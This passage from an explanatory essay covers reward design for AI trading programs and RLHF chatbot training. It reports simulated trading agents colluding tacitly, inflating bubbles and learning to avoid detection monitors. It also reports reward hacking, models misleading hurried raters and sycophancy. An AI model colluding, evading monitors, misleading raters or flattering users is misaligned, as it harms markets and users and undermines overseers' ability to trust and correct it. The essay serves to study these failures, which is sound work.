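where ρ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. The score is the annual return above the safe rate that she would find as good as the fund's record, if she could have it for certain. When ρ is 3, an ordinary month adds about 0.98 to the average and a month with a 40% loss adds 2.78. High values lower the score, so a crash counts far more than it does in a standard deviation.

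| Returns | Annual Sharpe ratio | Manipulation-proof score (ρ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Crash-prone fund, five years without a crash | 3.5 | 11.8% |
| Crash-prone fund, five years with one crash | 0.2 | −6.3% |
| Crash-prone fund, in the long run | 0.5 | 0.9% |
| Steady fund, in the long run | 0.5 | 3.9% |

The new score distinguishes the two funds that the Sharpe ratio did not. It doesn't fix the problem in the first row, because no formula can count a crash that isn't in the record. It also depends on ρ, which someone has to choose. When ρ is 4, the crash-prone fund scores −3.1% in the long run, so an investor with that ρ would be better off with the safe asset.

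### Strategies that worked in the past

Before anyone puts money into a trading strategy, its designer usually runs a *backtest*, a simulation of what the strategy would have earned on past prices. If the result is disappointing, the designer changes a rule and reruns the backtest. After enough changes, the strategy may fit chance patterns in past prices that will not recur. This is called *backtest overfitting*.

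Suppose a designer tests strategies that are all worthless, with true Sharpe ratios of zero. With five years of data, each strategy's estimated annual ratio has a standard error of about 0.45. If the strategies are unrelated, the best of ten will show a ratio of about 0.7 on average, the best of a hundred 1.1, and the best of a thousand 1.4. Readers most need to know how many strategies the designer tried, which a report of only the winning backtest leaves out.

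Quantopian let members of the public write trading algorithms and backtest them on its website. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), Wiecki, Campbell and two colleagues at the company examined 888 of these algorithms, each with at least six months of later data that its author could not have used. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more backtests an author had run, the further later results fell short of the backtest. An algorithm's volatility and worst loss were more useful predictors, and a machine-learning model that combined many features of the backtests explained 17% of the variation in later performance among algorithms it had not been trained on.

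Six months is a very short test, and a Sharpe ratio measured over it has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 1, even someone who knew every one of them exactly would explain only about a third of the variation in the measured ratios. But 2.5% is far below a third, and the machine-learning model did much better on the same kind of data. Overfitting would also produce the link between repeated backtests and later disappointment, although people who run many backtests may differ from other authors in other ways.

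### Choosing a reward for a trading program

Some trading programs use reinforcement learning, with recent prices and their current holdings as inputs. The simplest reward is the profit on each step, usually measured as a logarithmic return so that the rewards add up to total growth.

A Sharpe ratio is harder to use because it belongs to a whole record rather than to a single step. Designers therefore reward each step by roughly how much it changes the ratio so far. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) uses a common version of this:

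reward = z − ½Sz²,

where S is the ratio so far and z is how many standard deviations the latest return lies above the running average. This reward is highest when z equals 1/S, and it is negative when z is more than 2/S. In its calm years, the crash-prone fund has a monthly ratio of 1, so a program trained on its results would get the most reward for a month that earned 2% and would lose reward for any month that earned more than 3%. For a program that trades daily with an annual ratio of 1, the turning point is 16 standard deviations above average, so it hardly ever matters.

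Many designers also penalise *drawdown*, the fall from the portfolio's highest value so far. The reward in *PPO-HRAP* (2026) is the logarithm of each step's return minus several penalties. One penalty applies only when a drawdown gets deeper, and it increases when investors are nervous. If it applied to the whole drawdown at every step, a program that had moved into cash after a loss would keep being penalised for that loss. Another penalty discourages large changes in the portfolio, since each trade costs money, and a third keeps the portfolio close to a target for current market conditions. The program stops learning after training, so a badly chosen penalty affects its trades until someone retrains it.

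Adding penalties to the reward can change a trading program's behaviour substantially. In *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, Saidd (2026) trained a program to trade euros against dollars on hourly prices from 2022 to 2024. The first version was rewarded only for profit. Later versions added components in stages, including penalties for volatility, drawdown and excessive trading, until the reward had eleven components.

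| Reward | Total return | Largest drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 27.8% | 10.5% | 0.41 |
| Second version | 12.2% | 8.6% | 0.24 |
| Sixth version | 24.6% | 7.7% | 0.41 |
| All eleven components | 57.1% | 2.3% | 0.77 |

The full reward reduced the largest drawdown by more than three quarters and trading by about a quarter. Surprisingly, it also doubled the profit. All the results come from the prices that the programs trained on, so the profit-only program could have made the same trades and earned 57.1%. Its objective was right for making money, but training failed to achieve it. The full reward's extra components may have helped to overcome that failure, or the ranking may be luck, since Saidd ran each version only once. Limiting the program to three actions instead of ten made an even bigger difference, raising the Sharpe ratio from 0.77 to 2.43 while reducing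 the return to 33.2%.

A test on new data found something similar. Liu and Yang (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, trained programs to choose among the 200 largest American shares, using three rewards and two training algorithms, PPO and DDPG. They tested the programs on returns from 2000 to 2020, always training on earlier years. One of the rewards, the downside reward, resembles the Sharpe ratio but counts only losses as risk. The table shows the Sharpe ratios in the test.

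| Reward in training | PPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Return for downside risk | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The programs trained on the Sharpe ratio had the lowest Sharpe ratios, so the metric a designer wants to raise is not always the best one to train on. Liu and Yang suggest that return was easier to learn from because the programs' inputs were themselves returns on groups of shares. They say return was the best reward throughout, but the downside reward did better with DDPG.

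Combining several metrics can create new blind spots. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025) warn that a single metric can encourage reward hacking and propose a weighted sum of four. One of these is the Treynor ratio, which divides the return above the safe rate by *beta*, a measure of how much the portfolio moves with the market. A program that can buy shares and sell them short can bring its beta close to zero. A return of 2% above the safe rate scores 0.02 if beta is 1, but 2 if beta is 0.01. The paper's argument that the reward stays within limits assumes that beta does not get that low.

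Someone also has to choose the four weights. Srivastava and colleagues train a program for each of many combinations and compare the results on past prices. If the weights add up to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, there are 286 combinations, and each one requires another backtest. Trying to improve the objective this way can therefore make overfitting more likely.

These sophisticated methods aren't guaranteed to beat the rabbi's equal split. In the master's thesis *AI-Driven Portfolio Management*, Aarnio (2025) trained three kinds of program on ten large American companies, with a reward that accounted for risk and trading costs. From 2020 to 2024, the programs had Sharpe ratios between 0.81 and 0.92, while equal weights had 1.08. The differences were well within what chance could produce, so five years of returns couldn't show that the programs were worse.

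### What more data would cure

Extreme portfolios and overfitted backtests are statistical errors. With enough returns from an unchanging market, an analyst's estimates would converge on the true values and a worthless strategy would stop looking good. But even with unlimited data, the Sharpe ratio would count a windfall as risk and give the crash-prone fund and the steady fund the same score, which makes it the wrong objective for most investors. The programs that scored badly on the Sharpe ratio after training on it failed to achieve even the objective they were given, so they are not a pure example of either problem.

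Investors cannot wait 250 years, and markets change, partly because of other people's trading programs. The usual safeguard is to test a strategy on fresh data, which is good at detecting overfitting but bad at detecting hidden dangers. Suppose an investment company starts with 100 worthless strategies and 100 funds like the crash-prone one, and each year drops any that failed to beat the safe rate. A worthless strategy has about an even chance of surviving each year, so about 12 are left after three years. A crash-prone fund survives unless it crashes, and about 70 of those are left. The company has removed most of the worthless strategies, but more than four fifths of its money is now in funds that could lose 40% in a month.

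## How profit-seeking trading agents affect a market

Crash-prone funds and overfitted strategies hurt their owners. A trading program can also earn the profit its owner wanted, with no hidden risk to him, while making the market worse for everyone else. The owner would not call this misspecification, because he got what he asked for.

### What a market is for

Hall describes a financial market as a system for processing information. Traders act on news, and their trades set prices. Those prices let people pass risks to each other, as when an airline fixes the cost of next winter's fuel. They also guide decisions, since a company can raise money more cheaply when its share price is high. A market is *liquid* if people can buy or sell a lot without moving the price much. Its prices are *informative* if they reflect what traders know about an asset's value.

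Traders can make prices more accurate without caring about accuracy. Someone who knows that a share is worth more than its price buys it for profit, and the buying pushes the price up towards the right level. Profit is therefore a fairly good proxy for being useful to the market, but it is imperfect because some traders make money by predicting what other traders will do. If a share is already underpriced but a large fund is about to sell more of it, a trader who expects this can profit by selling first, which pushes the price even further below what the share is worth.

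In his 2024 speech, Hall imagined one AI trader of each kind, called Val and Flo. Both were possible future systems, and he said nothing like them was visible in the market. A survey by the Dutch regulator had found that trading firms used machine learning widely, but mostly in the form of simple regressions on recent prices and orders.

### Val, the value trader

Val is a neural network that has learned from past prices and economic data how the market should respond to news. It buys underpriced assets and sells overpriced ones, which pushes prices towards fair value. If it does this better than people can, investors will move their money to Val and its human rivals will leave. Hall has seen human traders leave on a smaller scale. Early in Hall's career, traders prepared several orders before each release of American employment figures and raced to submit the right one, but no sensible person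 now expects to make money that way.

Prices would be more accurate on ordinary days, but Hall expects such a market to be brittle. As more money follows one strategy, each trade earns less, and funds borrow to keep their returns up. Suppose the profit on a trade shrinks from 2% to 0.5%. Ignoring interest, a fund that still wants to earn 2% has to borrow enough to hold a position four times as large, and an unexpected 10% fall then costs it 40% of its capital instead of 10%.

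Hall compares this with Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel prizewinners. In the mid-1990s, banks and other funds hired mathematicians to pursue similar profits. LTCM's risk estimates left out turbulent periods such as 1987. The fund almost collapsed after the Asian and Russian financial crises, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue in 1998.

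Human limitations may protect a market from this kind of failure. Nobody can read everything, so traders read different things and disagree, and when some have to sell, others are willing to buy. If every firm used the best model and gave it all the available data, they might all sell at once. Hall accepts that AI traders could be as varied as people if firms trained them on different data and for different time horizons. Hall guesses that AI will make markets more varied at first and less varied later, as firms settle on the same methods.

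A theoretical result supports the later part of that guess. *Human Edge, Machine Limits*, a March 2026 working paper whose abstract appeared in National Affairs, models AI investors that start with different algorithms but converge on similar trading rules. A market might therefore not stay varied just because its trading programs start out different.

### Flo, who watches the other traders

Flo ignores fair value and predicts other traders. Some high-speed programs already do this in a simple way. They submit small orders to see how others respond, or they detect a large institution's order and trade in the same direction.

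A sudden shift in supply and demand would hurt Val, but Flo could profit from it. If bigger price swings bring bigger profits, training for profit will favour whatever makes the swings bigger, such as selling into a fall. Shocks are rare, so Flo might behave well for years before anyone noticed the problem. Hall also worries that several programs like Flo would learn to cooperate at other people's expense. When Hall spoke, there was already experimental evidence of such cooperation, though only from simulated markets.

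### Two traders and a piece of news

The simulations appear in Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their market adapts a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. In each period people trade a new asset, much like an option about to expire, which then pays out its true value. There are four kinds of participant:

- **Speculators** know the true value. The main experiments have two of them.
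- **Noise traders** buy or sell random amounts for reasons that have nothing to do with value.
- **Investors who ignore news** buy more when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell more when it is above.
- **A market maker** sets the price after seeing the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, but not who placed them. It tries to avoid both pricing errors and large holdings of the asset.

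A speculator earns the difference between the asset's value and its price on each unit, but buying more raises the price for both speculators. Suppose the asset is usually worth £100 and is now worth £124. With no noise traders for now, the price rises by £1 for every 1,000 units the speculators buy.

| What the speculators do | Units bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 8,000 each | £116 | £64,000 each |
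| Act as a cartel | 6,000 each | £112 | £72,000 each |
| One breaks ranks | 9,000 and 6,000 | £115 | £81,000 and £54,000 |

When both speculators buy 8,000, neither can do better by changing its own order. They would both earn more as a cartel, but then each would be tempted to buy 9,000. The cartel earns more by making the price less informative. The price rises by only £12 of the £24 it should, compared with £16 under competition.

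Economists have usually thought that people need to communicate to hold such a cartel together. Dou and colleagues tested whether programs could do without.

### Traders that learn from a table

They replaced the speculators with programs that use *Q-learning*, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table that scores every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the asset's value now, the previous asset's value and the previous price. With 10 possible values, 31 prices and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. After each trade the program updates one of them:

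new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation).

Here α = 0.01 sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and ρ = 0.95 is the weight on future profits. Each program places random orders at first, then increasingly picks the order with the highest score. It cannot communicate with the other program or see the other program's orders, and its only objective is its own profit.

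The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and continued every run until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods. In a market with very little noise, the programs' profits were about three quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, or roughly 10% above the competitive level. In the example, each speculator would buy 7,000 units at £114 and earn £70,000. In a market with a lot of noise, the programs earned about as much but had learned a different way to do it.

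### Punishment in a quiet market

When there is little noise, the price shows how much the speculators bought. If they normally buy 7,000 units each, a price above £114 suggests that one of them bought more. The programs learned to place modest orders as long as the previous price was moderate, and large ones after it had moved too far, which economists call a *price-trigger strategy*. Large orders cut both programs' profits, so switching to them works as a punishment.

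Three tests support this account. In the first, the researchers added an unexpected noise order to a market where the programs had finished learning. A shock of 0.25% of a program's usual order had no effect on later orders. Shocks of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made both programs trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts, even though neither had deviated from its usual trading.

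In the second test, the researchers forced one program to place a larger order for a single period. It gained at the other's expense. Both then traded aggressively and earned less. In the third test, the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' tables, and the extra profit disappeared.

The tables contain no representation of a rival or a threat. While both programs place orders at random, large orders earn the most and score highest. Once both regularly place large orders, profits fall, and the scores for large orders fall with them. Eventually small orders score higher in situations that follow a moderate price. If both programs then place small orders, the price stays moderate and both do well, so the scores for small orders keep rising. After a big price move, large orders still score higher.

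### Caution in a noisy market

When noise traders place large orders, it is hard to tell from the price what the speculators did, so a price trigger cannot work. The programs still learned to place small orders because of a bias in how they learn. Similarly, someone who gets a bad meal at a good restaurant may never go back and find out that it was bad luck. If her first meal is unusually good, she returns and soon learns what the restaurant is normally like.

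A program that buys a lot just as noise traders are buying loses heavily. It lowers its score for that order and seldom tries it again, so the score stays too low. After a lucky gain, the program repeats the order until the score settles at a realistic level. Large orders produce bigger gains and losses than small ones, so programs are more likely to abandon them after bad luck. When two such programs trade in the same market, both end up trading too cautiously, and each profits from the other's caution.

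In this market, the researchers forced one program to place a larger order. It earned more, and the other program did not react. The first program then went straight back to its smaller order, although it could have kept the extra profit. Dou and colleagues call this route "artificial stupidity" and the price-trigger route "artificial intelligence".

More noise in the market weakens the price trigger but strengthens the learning bias, so the extra profits are smallest at intermediate levels of noise. Putting more weight on future profits helps sustain the price trigger but has little effect on the bias. The price trigger also requires plenty of investors who ignore news. With too few of them, the market maker focuses on setting an accurate price, and the speculators have to trade so carefully to avoid revealing what they know that noise mostly determines the price. The learning bias then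 produces the extra profits, however little noise there is.

### Who pays

By either route, higher collusive profits went with lower liquidity, less informative prices and larger pricing errors. Dou and colleagues plot these effects as curves without an overall percentage, but the example gives an idea of their size. At £114, the price is £10 below the true value, compared with £8 under competition, so the error is 25% larger, although the speculators' profits are only 9% higher.

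In the quiet market, each speculator earned about 54 units of money per period, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. In the noisy market, the speculators earned the same, but noise traders bore about 20 of the 108 units lost. Market makers broke even. Collusion added about a tenth to these losses. The rest would also occur under competition, because traders who know an asset's value profit from those who don't.

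Collusion weakened and pricing errors shrank as the researchers raised the number of speculators from two to nine. In the quiet market, however, the extra profits began to fall only once there were at least four speculators.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour. Under their definition, traders collude if they earn more than they would under competition, and if each could gain in the short term by deviating from this behaviour at the others' expense.

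The word fits the price-trigger programs reasonably well, since the prospect of lower profits keeps each of them in line. It is a stretch for the cautious ones, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier researchers would not count them. But people who rely on the price get the same bad information in both cases. Both kinds of program also go beyond the ordinary caution of traders who know that their orders move prices. That caution makes competing speculators stop at £116 instead of buying until the price reaches £124, and the competitive benchmark already allows for it.

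### From the simulation to a real market

Dou and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. Q-learning with a table is much simpler than the neural networks Hall had in mind, and traders built on language models might behave differently from both. In the March 2025 version, every speculator used the same algorithm with identical settings, which made collusion easier. The July version reports similar results for a wide range of settings.

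Real firms' programs might become alike if they rely on the same suppliers or the same underlying models. Dou and colleagues also suggest that firms would avoid better algorithms, because an upgrade by one would lead the others to upgrade too, until nobody made much profit. This is unconvincing, because a firm that upgraded first would profit until the others caught up. Each firm is therefore tempted to upgrade, just as a cartel member is tempted to break the cartel's agreement, and Dou and colleagues assume that firms can already resist this temptation.

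Another limitation is that the runs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade per second around the clock, that is between about eight months and 1,600 years. Firms therefore tend to train such programs in simulated markets, according to the paper. The programs in the experiments learned by trading against each other, but a firm's simulator contains only the firm's guess at how its rivals trade. A program that had learned to cooperate with simulated rivals might not cooperate with real ones, which makes the price-trigger route less likely than the experiments suggest. The learning bias could still occur, because a noisy simulator can make a program too cautious whoever its rivals are.

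Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, is more confident and considers the results quite credible as a guide to real markets. Goldstein's reason is that people may behave differently in a laboratory than in ordinary life, but these programs do not change their behaviour because they are in an experiment. This answers one worry about experiments but leaves open the more serious question of whether the simulated market resembles a real one closely enough.

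Evidence from real markets is hard to get because researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Dou and colleagues say that leading hedge funds are increasingly adopting AI, and that the American regulator has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. Neither is evidence that independent AI speculators are trading against each other at any scale, let alone colluding.

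### Speculators that plan ahead

The Q-learning programs react to situations as they arise. In follow-up work, the same three economists gave speculators a planning module, which predicts how today's trades will affect later prices. They also added *trend followers*, who buy because a price has been rising and sell because it has been falling. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reported in October that AI speculators with this module could coordinate to manipulate the trend followers.

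Suppose a share trades at £100 when news arrives that makes it worth £110. Competing speculators buy it until the price is close to £110. Planning speculators instead keep buying together, the rising price attracts trend followers, and the share reaches £120. The speculators then sell to the trend followers, and the price falls back to £110. A trend follower who bought at £118 has lost £8 a share. Goldstein describes the same pattern in the simulations, where the programs amplified a real change in value and then unwound their positions.

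Creating a bubble is harder to coordinate than modest trading. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) identifies two obstacles. Once the price has reached £120, each speculator does best by selling before the others, so the plan tends to fail at the peak. And if no large bubble forms, it is difficult to punish a speculator that deviated from the plan. The programs overcame both obstacles with a more elaborate set of price triggers, again without communicating. They settled on creating bubbles when trend following was strong.

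These programs learned to profit from price swings they had helped to cause, so Flo now has a simulated counterpart. To do the same, real speculators would have to find enough trend followers. Other traders could also stop a bubble from growing if they had enough money to bet against it. The simulation includes such traders but limits what they can do.

### Kill switches and stress tests

Hall wants firms to set limits on each program's risk and losses, and to keep a person in charge who can turn it off with a *kill switch*. A manager who chooses a complex program over a simpler one would be responsible for whatever it does. Hall also suggests using neural networks only to discover trading signals, and trading on those signals with simpler programs. Hall understood that some firms were already doing this.

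A kill switch is useful against a program that starts trading erratically, but it would do little about the collusion in the simulations. A colluding program makes steady profits from modest orders, so nothing would alarm its manager. Even if he understood why it was so profitable, he would have no financial reason to turn it off. Flo's harmful behaviour might appear only during a crash, when a manager would have very little time to react.

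Stress tests could reveal more. Hall proposes that firms and regulators search for conditions in which a program behaves badly, and repeat the tests as it learns. In the experiments, researchers discovered the punishments by disturbing the price and watching how the programs responded. A regulator could do the same with several firms' programs in a simulated market. This test would not detect programs that are merely too cautious, since they don't punish anyone.

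Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI traders may represent the world in ways that do not translate into human concepts, so people can neither fully specify the traders' objectives nor verify them from outside. Brunnermeier therefore recommends simpler rules for central banks and separate markets that preserve a human fallback.

The price-trigger experiments are a partial counterexample to Brunnermeier's worry, because the researchers learned a lot about the programs from their behaviour alone. But those programs had small tables and could not recognise a test, and the researchers could rerun their market as often as they liked. The worry is more plausible for a system that models the people testing it.

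Regulators could make the learning bias worse by limiting programs' memory or complexity, Dou and colleagues warn. Preventing programs from remembering past prices eliminated the extra profit in the quiet market, but such limits could also lead programs to trade too cautiously for a different reason.

### Obeying the rules or not getting caught

Flo's objective could also include the rules. Human traders can profit from market abuse too, and regulators forbid it. Hall suggests that firms could train a program to respect the rulebook, much as the AI company Anthropic trained a language model in 2022 to follow a written "constitution". The model assessed its own answers against the written principles, and training moved it towards answers that fit them better. Regulators or exchanges could require firms to include their rules in a program's objective, but Hall is unsure this is necessary because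 managers are already responsible for what their programs do.

A Q-learning trader cannot read rules, so someone would have to turn each one into a penalty, which would apply only when a monitoring system detected a breach. Suppose a forbidden trade earns £100,000 and the penalty is £1 million. If the monitor detects one breach in five, the average penalty is £200,000, and the program learns to avoid the trade. But if the program finds a way to make the trade that the monitor detects only one time in twenty, the average penalty is £50,000, and it learns to trade that way. The training discourages a breach only if the monitor detects it often enough to make it unprofitable, whereas the regulator wants to prevent breaches whether or not they are detected.

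Hall therefore wants tests of whether a program values compliance itself or only avoids getting caught. Its trading record cannot settle this, because a program that breaks the rules undetected can have the same clean record as one that never breaks them. Testers could instead simulate a market where a forbidden trade is profitable and the usual monitor is off, while they record everything by other means. A program that makes the trade only when the monitor is off has learned to avoid the monitor. A clean result would be less conclusive, because a sufficiently capable program might recognise the test. Hall notes that such deception is a problem throughout AI safety.

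A trading program could follow the traditional rules against collusion and still collude, for example by buying 7,000 units instead of 8,000. Goldstein points out that regulators have traditionally acted only when they had evidence of communication or intent, and the simulated speculators neither communicated nor intended to collude.

Regulators could define the offence by its effects instead, but they would need to know what competitive trading looks like. Researchers can calculate that the price in the simulation should be £116, but nobody knows this figure in a real market, and a firm that buys less than it might have could just be less sure of the news. A rule requiring it to buy more would be hard to justify, since traders are normally free not to trade. It may be easier to encourage more firms to compete. Having more firms reduced collusion by both routes in the experiments, and this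 approach doesn't require anyone to work out what a program has learned.

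## How systems are trained on human approval

Profit measures how well a trading program performs, but no such figure exists for a wedding speech or an explanation of a tax form. If McDowell and Polanyi are right, nobody could write a formula to calculate one. Most people can still read two wedding speeches and say which is better. AI companies train chatbots on large numbers of such choices, using a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

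### Turning choices into scores

A company starts with a language model that can already write passable answers. It collects requests, has the model write two answers to each, and pays people to say which they prefer. Engineers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a second network that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. This number becomes the language model's objective. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

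Engineers usually link scores to choices with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, 2 points to 88%, and 3 points to 95%.

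Raters never see or supply a score. For each pair, the training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the reward model puts A 1 point ahead, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average penalty. Because the reward model works from the text of the answers, it can also score answers that nobody has compared. Reinforcement learning needs scores for huge numbers of such answers.

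The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A high score therefore means that people would probably prefer that answer to the others, but all of the answers could be bad.

### What comparisons capture

Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. This took about 900 choices, made in less than an hour. The person only had to recognise a backflip, whereas a written metric would have had to specify the height, rotation and landing. The robot might have met all three requirements and still looked very awkward.

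The method works for language too. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on human feedback, and reported that people preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. GPT-3 had learned more, but OpenAI had trained it to continue text, and people wanted it to follow instructions.

A rater's comparison of two answers is better evidence of preference than most of what a recommender collects, because the rater has read both answers and thought about which is better, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may have clicked out of habit. But the rater is usually a paid stranger who does not bear the consequences of the answer.

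### What raters miss

Raters can only judge what they see. In another of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the raters.

Answers in text can hide faults in the same way, especially from someone in a hurry. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to check answers from a model before and after it was trained on human feedback. After training, people approved of more answers, but the answers were correct no more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions on long passages and by about 18 for programming problems. Nobody had asked for misleading answers, but training rewarded whatever raters approved of, including wrong answers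 whose faults they had no time to notice.

Raters also disagree. The contractors who compared answers for Ouyang's team agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement was probably carelessness and some of it taste, but a single score treats both as noise. Suppose 60% of raters strongly prefer short answers and 40% strongly prefer long ones. The best-fitting scores put short answers 0.41 ahead, the same gap as if every rater mildly preferred them. A language model trained hard to raise its score will then give everyone short answers. An all-jazz playlist made sense when the service could not ask the listener, but here the raters did express their tastes and the fitting procedure averaged them.

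The Bradley-Terry formula also mispredicts choices between the two films. If people split evenly between the scratched print of *Tokyo Story* and *Some Like It Hot*, the two get the same score. If 95% prefer the clean print of *Tokyo Story* to the scratched one, the clean print scores 2.94 points more. The formula then predicts that 95% would choose the clean print over *Some Like It Hot*, though almost nobody picks a drama over a farce because of the print. Reward models make the same kind of mistake when people nearly always prefer an answer with a small, obvious improvement, such as a fixed typo, to an otherwise identical one.

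### A model in place of the raters

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far engineers could push a reward model's score before the answers got worse. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This *gold* model chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers used its choices to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the models trained on its choices because real preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture completely.

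The researchers optimised using reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, which leaves the language model unchanged, has it write n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

They described the results with simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score was close to

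d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α governs the early gains and β how quickly they erode. The table uses the first formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers compared (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | 0.50 |

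The gold score peaks at about 1,400 answers, but ten answers give 72% of the possible gain. Gao and colleagues chose the real formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Few people would compare a billion answers, so best-of-n seldom goes far past the peak. Reinforcement learning can go further past it because each step builds on the one before.

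Larger reward models reached higher peaks and declined less afterwards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger language model overshot no more than a smaller one, but the researchers tried only two sizes.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, longer answers might always be better among ordinary answers, so a reward model learns to favour length. Training then produces answers far longer than any in the comparisons, and the extra length stops helping. The team had seen models do this in other experiments. Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the fall, since they only make the true value rise more slowly than the score, as they did for the playlists.

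The experiment measures only the gap between a reward model and its raters. If the raters are wrong, as with the robot hand, the gold score is wrong too, and a system could score perfectly on it and still disappoint people.

### What later experiments changed

The rise and fall has appeared in many other settings. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way when engineers optimise too far.

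Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to find out how much difference more data would make. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score each one could produce. That score rose roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, which means it grew very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) from 2.53 to 3.55, and raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

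That last figure is an extrapolation far beyond the data. For the smallest reward model, a formula using ln M without the square root fitted almost as well, and it gives 150 million instead. Under either formula, improving a reward model further soon requires many more comparisons. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to change about a third of the labels, but the labels still came from a model, not people.

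Other work has questioned whether true quality has to rise before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. It also cites a theoretical analysis in which, depending on the proxy's errors, true quality can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

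*Better Call Reward* (2026) seems to have found a case where accuracy fell from the start of training. It trained a model to answer legal questions, using a reward that turned out to favour the look of legal writing. The model answered 50% of test questions correctly after 15 steps of training, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while its reward went up. By the end, its answers were longer, with more citations and more legal jargon. On a larger set of 320 questions, it got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and only four right that it had got wrong. Waiting for accuracy to peak before stopping training would not have helped, because accuracy apparently never rose.

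A reward model's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to its usefulness. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that its accuracy among the best answers is what counts, because training selects those answers. A reward model could always distinguish good essays from gibberish, and so do well on a test of randomly chosen essays, yet be useless for distinguishing a good essay from an excellent one.

### Learning to flatter

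People like others to agree with them, and this includes the people who rate chatbot answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined comparisons that people had made between chatbot answers and found that one of the best predictors of which answer a person preferred was whether it matched the user's views. They also tested five leading assistants and found that all of them showed *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by dropping a correct answer when the user doubts it.

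The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that, together, the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results from its standard tests and from a live trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update because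 users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

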